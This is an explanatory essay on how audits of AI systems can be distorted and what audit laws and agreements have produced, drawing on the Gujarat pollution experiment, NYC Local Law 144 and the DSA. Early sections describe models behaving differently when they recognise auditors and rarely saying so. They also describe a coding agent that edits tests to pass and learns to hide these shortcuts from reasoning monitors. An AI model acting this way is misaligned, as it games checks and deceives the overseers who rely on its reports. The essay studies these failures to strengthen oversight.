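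These averages are tiny, but a few individuals produced much larger shifts. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but it showed the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more suspicion than average. AI safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but produced eight of the ten largest overall shifts.

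Askell's identity lowered the stated confidence of 22 out of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant for 16 of them. The models' written reasoning seldom revealed this influence. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned recognising the user in 0.84% of trials and being tested in 1.5%. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning. The newest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, although Gemini 3.5 Flash still did so 63% of the time.

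Zhong and colleagues saw no obvious harm in this. Most of their tasks measured a model's opinions about itself or others, and a model that is slightly less sure of itself is not dangerous. But auditors are often people whose names or employers trigger the shift, so an auditor who works under their own name may see slightly different behaviour from what customers see. Tests with made-up users and companies would miss any behaviour that depends on a real identity. Auditors could run the same tasks under several identities and compare the results, but that would reveal only differences tied to the identities they tried.

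### Training on the measure

In reinforcement learning, a model gradually produces more of whatever earns a high score. If the score depends on the same signs of misbehaviour that an auditor looks for, training can remove those signs without stopping the misbehaviour.

A company could accidentally train a model to hide its misbehaviour from auditors who read its reasoning. Suppose a company wants to penalise its coding agent for taking shortcuts, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes, but mistakenly applies the penalty to the agent's written reasoning. Before the training, the agent takes shortcuts in 200 of 1,000 tasks and mentions 150 of them in its reasoning. Afterwards, it takes 190 and mentions 40. An auditor who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would report a 73% fall, although the actual number fell by only 5% and the number of unmentioned shortcuts tripled from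 50 to 150.

The makers could discover the problem only if they had another way to detect shortcuts, such as checking which files the agent had changed. An auditor who sees only the written reasoning could not tell whether a model had stopped cheating or just stopped mentioning it. Cotra has the same doubt, on a larger scale, about companies' alignment scores.

An outside auditor can protect a test by keeping it secret. Suppose the coding agent fails 1% of 1,000 public tasks and 6% of 1,000 secret tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Chance could not explain the gap, so the auditor would suspect that the agent had learned the public tasks in training. The secret tasks stop being a reliable test once the developer has seen them, which is one reason to give measures an expiry date.

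### Auditors who depend on the company

Expert judgement gives a model no fixed measure to learn, but a model that behaves differently under test will mislead experts too. The larger worry is the expert's independence, because in most industries the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again.

A company can benefit from choosing its auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose ten audit firms differ in how strict they are, and three of them would pass the coding agent. The agent's makers will prefer one of those three, and over the years the strict firms will lose business. Auditors' thinking may also shift. Max Bazerman and colleagues, whose work the Gujarat researchers cite, argued that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

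#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court had required heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. Auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the regulator.

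Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, although the rules looked strict. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Under the rules, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence.

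The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not switch.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, then about $900, whatever the report concluded.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
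- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If an auditor falsified ten readings, there was an 89% chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10). A single mismatch would prove little, because pollution varies from day to day, but a consistent pattern of mismatches would be hard to explain any other way.

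Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors at these plants had reported that 7% of readings for dust from boiler chimneys were above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit.

| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' repeat readings |
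|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old rules than in the engineers' findings. The new rules cut that excess by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some false reports remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% in the table shows.

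Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, which dropped by 0.30 standard deviations. At plants that discharged without further treatment, a drop of that size would lower biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of how dirty water is, by about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. The average had been more than six times the limit, so it would still be far too high after that drop.

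The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants. About 10% of the plants in the study had lost their water or electricity supply at least once in the previous year. Better audits changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator read the reports and could punish the plants.

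The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since the plants received them as a package. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the bonus's start date wasn't randomised, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

Gujarat's auditors compared measurements with fixed limits, so their work was much closer to an outcome-based audit than to an expert's overall verdict. Although the limits were set in advance, the auditors still reported dishonestly, because they could choose what number to write down, but the same measurements also made it possible to expose them.

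#### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

The United States has tried to deal with the conflict in accounting by supervising auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board's inspectors check the working papers from a sample of audits each year.

In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without collecting enough evidence to support it. The accounts themselves may still have been correct. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

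These figures show that auditors often sign opinions without enough evidence, despite professional exams, legal duties of independence and decades of practice. AI auditors have fewer of these supports, and no public body routinely reopens their files. The figures can't show how much harm the payment system does. Clients pay all these firms, so payment alone can't explain why the largest did better than the rest.

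#### Audit as ritual

An audit can also become a formality without any bribe or pressure. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Organisations respond by producing the documents that auditors want to see. The audit reassures the public, who may learn very little from it about how good the work is.

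Gujarat's old system was close to what Power described. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, but plants kept buying them and the regulator kept filing them after a cursory review. AI auditors who checked only a company's written plans would end up in a similar position.

Power interprets how auditing spread through British public life but does not measure how often audits are empty. His argument also applies to some audits more than others. For example, the engineers who repeated the readings in Gujarat measured the pollution itself, so a plant could not satisfy them with documents.

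### Auditors inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan.

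Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The company said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

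Working inside the company could help auditors deal with several distortions of counts. An auditor who sees how a model is trained can discover that a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts penalised the model's reasoning instead. An auditor who can search internal logs can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in daily work. An outsider with a few weeks' access to a finished model can't make either check.

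#### Critics of the plan

Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report, whereas bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, explained this difference to CNBC, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) summarises CNBC's report in Chinese. Hill thinks that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and are free to ignore them, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department.

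Hill does not consider bank supervision a complete success either. Supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses, and critics often accused them afterwards of being too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which favours large companies over small ones. The same report quotes Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models. He says evaluators have no veto but can find risks a developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before release.

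Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can push companies into a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's financial stake is a reason to want someone else to write the rules, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

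Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic can withdraw. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that accountants would have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

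METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers cannot tell how much a friendship biases a review, so they cannot correct for it. METR has accepted Anthropic's overall verdict in review after review, which could mean that the verdicts were right or that its reviewers were reluctant to accuse people they know. Still, its blunt criticism of Anthropic's arguments suggests that it is not simply doing the company a favour.

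Payment seems to be a smaller problem than it was in Gujarat. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. METR still depends on each company for access, and a company that disliked its findings could invite a different evaluator next time.

#### Who controls publication

When Amodei made the commitment, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that evaluators would have the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before METR published its November assessment.

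Some secrecy is reasonable, but a company that can remove evidence from a report can change how convincing it is without changing its conclusion. METR's right to disclose the redactions protects readers from being misled about how much of the evidence they are seeing, but they still can't know whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the missing evidence.

Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators deeper access than auditors had in the Gujarat experiment, but it lacks most of the safeguards that kept those auditors honest. Anthropic chose its own evaluators, no outside body repeats a random sample of their work, and no regulator is prepared to act on their reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A legal requirement could stop companies from sending evaluators away, but whether it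 made them more independent would depend on who appointed and paid them.

### Which distortions leave a trace

Some distortions come to light years later and others may never, depending largely on whether someone outside the company can get a second source of evidence.

| Distortion | What could reveal it | Who could look |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave incidents out of the records | Medical files, insurance claims or customers' complaints | Regulators, insurers and courts |
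| A product behaves well only under test | Measurements in ordinary use | Anyone, for a car; mainly the developer, for a private AI agent |
| A developer trains a model on the measure | A test the developer has not seen, or the training records | Outside testers, or auditors inside the company |
| An auditor reports a false measurement | A second measurement soon afterwards | Another auditor |
| An auditor judges too leniently | Other reviewers' verdicts on the same evidence, over many audits | Anyone with access to that evidence |
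| A company removes evidence from a report | The full version | The auditor, or a regulator with legal powers |

Researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to catch it cheating on emissions tests, because anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust. Researchers can also buy access to a public AI model, but they can't observe how customers use it or how the developer uses its unreleased models. In those cases, the developer holds both the test results and the records that might contradict them.

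Lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false measurement, because honest experts often disagree. An investigator would have to look for a pattern of disagreements in which the auditor is usually the more lenient side. Suppose independent reviewers re-examine an auditor's files and disagree with 20 of the verdicts, and the auditor was the more lenient in 17. If neither side tended to be more lenient, the auditor would be the more lenient in 17 or more of the 20 only about once in 800 times. Such a pattern would justify a closer look, although the auditor might simply apply a different standard. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, each publishing a few risk reports a year, so it could take a decade to collect 20 disagreements with one auditor.

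Investigators also need the evidence to be preserved. Engineers in Gujarat usually repeated a reading within weeks, before conditions at the plant had changed much, but an AI company may delete its logs or retire a model within months. Developers could deposit the full evidence behind each audit, including whatever they redact, with a public body that keeps it sealed. If a disaster or a whistleblower later cast doubt on the verdict, investigators could review the evidence, as PCAOB inspectors review accountants' working papers.

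## What AI audit laws and agreements have produced so far

Two of the first laws to require audits of algorithms use opposite methods. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, specifies the number that auditors of hiring software must calculate. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines, requires auditors to give an opinion. Later rules for the most advanced AI models mostly do not specify a method.

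### New York's impact ratio

A New York employer that relies on software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine the software every year, and must post a summary on its website. Under rules from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), the auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the software selects, then compares each share with that of the most selected group:

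impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software puts forward 80 of 200 men (40%) and 60 of 200 women (30%), the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have long used to flag possible discrimination for a closer look.

Local Law 144 has no such threshold. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers that the law does not require any specific action in response to the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4, keep using the software and still comply, although other discrimination laws would apply. The law therefore prescribes the measurement in an outcome-based audit but not the limit that determines whether a system passes.

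The required impact ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. The law doesn't require auditors to test whether a gap could be due to chance. This matters for small employers, because with 20 applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.75 could mean that eight men and six women were selected. The law also doesn't require auditors to check whether the software picks people who can do the job. One commenter on the draft rules warned the department that an audit based only on impact ratios would be oversimplified and misleading, because bias also depends on whether the scores are valid.

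When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, though this may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

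#### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one.

Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The rules require auditors to divide by the selection rate of the most selected group, which cannot produce a ratio above 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, so auditors did not all calculate it the same way.

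The reports differed more in the data they used than in how they calculated the ratios. The law lets auditors use "test data" if an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor used randomly generated scores. The law also allows several employers to pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

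Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits were missing this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the gaps could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate must lie between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose the software selects 70 of 200 women (35%) and 40% of men, a ratio of 0.875. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would be 70 ÷ 300 and the ratio 0.58. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.42. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing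 applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high for a law meant to reveal discrimination.

#### Why so few employers published

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), counted how many employers were publishing audits. In late 2023, five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

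The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software's output outweighs every other factor, is the sole factor, or overrules a human decision. If two employers use the same software, only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders who can't find an audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

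Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for a single violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Such choices can badly distort the public record. If 50 of 100 employers had a ratio below 0.8 and only five of them published their audits, while the other 50 all did, 9% of the published audits would show a low ratio. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, which would fit this explanation. The later finding that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio conflicts with theirs less than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low at random, an audit with 20 of them would have a 38% chance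 of including a low one. Still, many employers evidently published unflattering results, so fear of lawsuits can't be the only explanation.

#### The Comptroller checks the enforcer

New York City relied on complaints to find violations of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years that helps explain why. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

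The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data. Because the review covered only companies that had published something, it could not show how many others should have done so.

Part of the problem was a lack of expertise. In June 2025 the department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga (2025), told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it. The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that the department had made little use of it.

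The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Most test complaints were misdirected, so that lack of evidence is weak reassurance. Timko and Schmidt, who report this reply, work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

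Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November client note, describes a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority and has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. More inspections would probably lead more employers to publish audits, but those audits would still contain the same ratio, with no limit set on it.

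Other states have not copied New York's method. Connecticut's new law takes effect in October 2027 and borrows from Local Law 144, but Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the Connecticut law requires employers to notify applicants instead of commissioning bias audits. Courts may still consider an employer's tests for bias when someone sues.

### Opinions under the Digital Services Act

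Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, such as assessing the risks its service poses to society, reducing them, and letting users appeal when it removes their posts. *The argument for holistic AI audits* calls this a governance audit because it focuses on a company's procedures.

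For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the company complied, "positive with comments" means it complied but should make improvements, and "negative" means it did not comply. An auditor who can't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion must explain why.

The European Commission's rules for these audits also require auditors to reach "reasonable" assurance, an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor has to collect enough evidence to state that the company complied. With "limited" assurance, an auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the company did not comply.

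A fixed rule then makes the overall opinion negative if any one of the separate conclusions is negative. This resembles the combination of expert ratings and a mechanical rule that Meehl's findings support, but the rule is severe. A platform with 30 duties and an independent 95% chance of satisfying the auditor on each would avoid a negative overall opinion only 21% of the time (0.95^30). A platform that failed one minor duty gets the same overall opinion as one that failed 20, so readers learn much more from the individual conclusions.

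Platforms began publishing the reports in late 2024. They are hard to compare because the law describes many duties in general terms and different firms audit different platforms. For example, a platform must assess its risks "diligently". If a platform followed a careful procedure but never considered whether its videos keep teenagers awake, one auditor might check only the procedure and conclude "positive", while another might check whether the platform had covered the main risks and conclude "negative". Regulators could measure how often auditors disagree by having two firms audit the same platform separately, as the Braithwaites did with nursing homes.

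*The argument for holistic AI audits*, written before the first reports came out, identified another weakness. Unlike New York's auditors, these auditors don't have to measure a platform's results, so they could approve well-meant safeguards that don't work, like the daily floor clearing in OSHA's guide. The post also argued that without suitable baselines it would be hard to tell whether a platform was getting safer.

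### Rules for the most advanced models

None of the main rules for frontier AI developers sets a limit on how much harm their models may cause in use. The rules differ mainly in whether they require an outsider to examine the developer.

| Law or agreement | Is an outside examination required? | Counts, judgement or neither |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Neither, though developers must report certain incidents |
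| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year | Mainly judgement |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, with exceptions, for companies that sign | Test results and judgement |
| White House accord | Six companies have promised to hire an auditor | Neither |

#### California and the states that followed

SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

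*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies powers to check what the companies report. Singer and his co-authors consider the law a first step and want California to strengthen the organisations that could do the checking.

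New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have yearly independent audits and sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and contributed to this one's wording.

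The Illinois law also requires each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. An audit against a company's own framework can be only as demanding as that framework. A developer that promises "appropriate monitoring" is much less likely to fail the audit than one that promises to catch 95% of planted attacks, so an annual audit could encourage vaguer promises unless someone else sets minimum standards.

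California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene groups that will develop standards and procedures for AI auditors. The state's AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how the state might license auditors. The three laws leave open whether auditors should count harm or judge risk.

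#### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before the sale of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies can usually do the assessment themselves, but some products and some biometric systems need an outside body. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, leaving the details to technical standards and the company's own choices.

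The EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to reduce any risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, but the European Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf.

The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model. There are exceptions if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed the process, or if the company searched properly and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception may matter a good deal while few people have the skills to test frontier models.

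The code also calls for each signatory to define measurable levels of risk for its models in advance, based mainly on what they can do. For example, a company might specify that a model has reached a dangerous level once it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. The company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

#### The White House accord

In late September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the White House published a timetable, which Stan sets out:

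- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The timetable doesn't say when the auditors must finish or what evidence they should use. Auditors also need criteria to audit against, but the companies have until a month after hiring them to put minimum standards in place. Each company can therefore write many of its own audit criteria after choosing its auditor.

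One company could meet the deadline by hiring an accountant to confirm that its new safety team exists, and another by giving researchers full access to its models and logs. Both could say they had an external auditor, so readers would need to know which of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels each audit had reached.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An audit reduces harm only if someone responds to it. In November 2026, the Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined how AI companies had publicly responded to outside evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and other evaluators, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

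Most of these findings did not describe a danger that a particular company could be expected to fix. Casper and his co-authors narrowed them to 211 unfavourable findings that concerned identifiable models or developers and might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and the company had to link it publicly to the finding. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and that only one case involved binding action.

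The 86% may overstate the share of risks that companies ignored, because a company may fix a fault quietly, or fix it before the evaluator publishes and never mention who found it. It might also prefer not to explain a new safeguard to people who would try to get round it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a silent company did nothing or did the work in private, the same difficulty faced by the students who searched for New York's missing audits. But quiet fixes would have to be very common to make the result reassuring. Even if companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, 43% of the significant risks would still not have received a proper response.

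Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, medicine, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures modelled on those industries, covering access, response, repair and follow-up, could make AI companies respond more consistently.

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that gets anything less than a fully positive audit has one month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so and describe any alternative measures. It must then publish this reply with the audit, so readers can see whether the platform replied, even if the reply is unconvincing. None of the dated commitments in the White House accord requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or respond to them.
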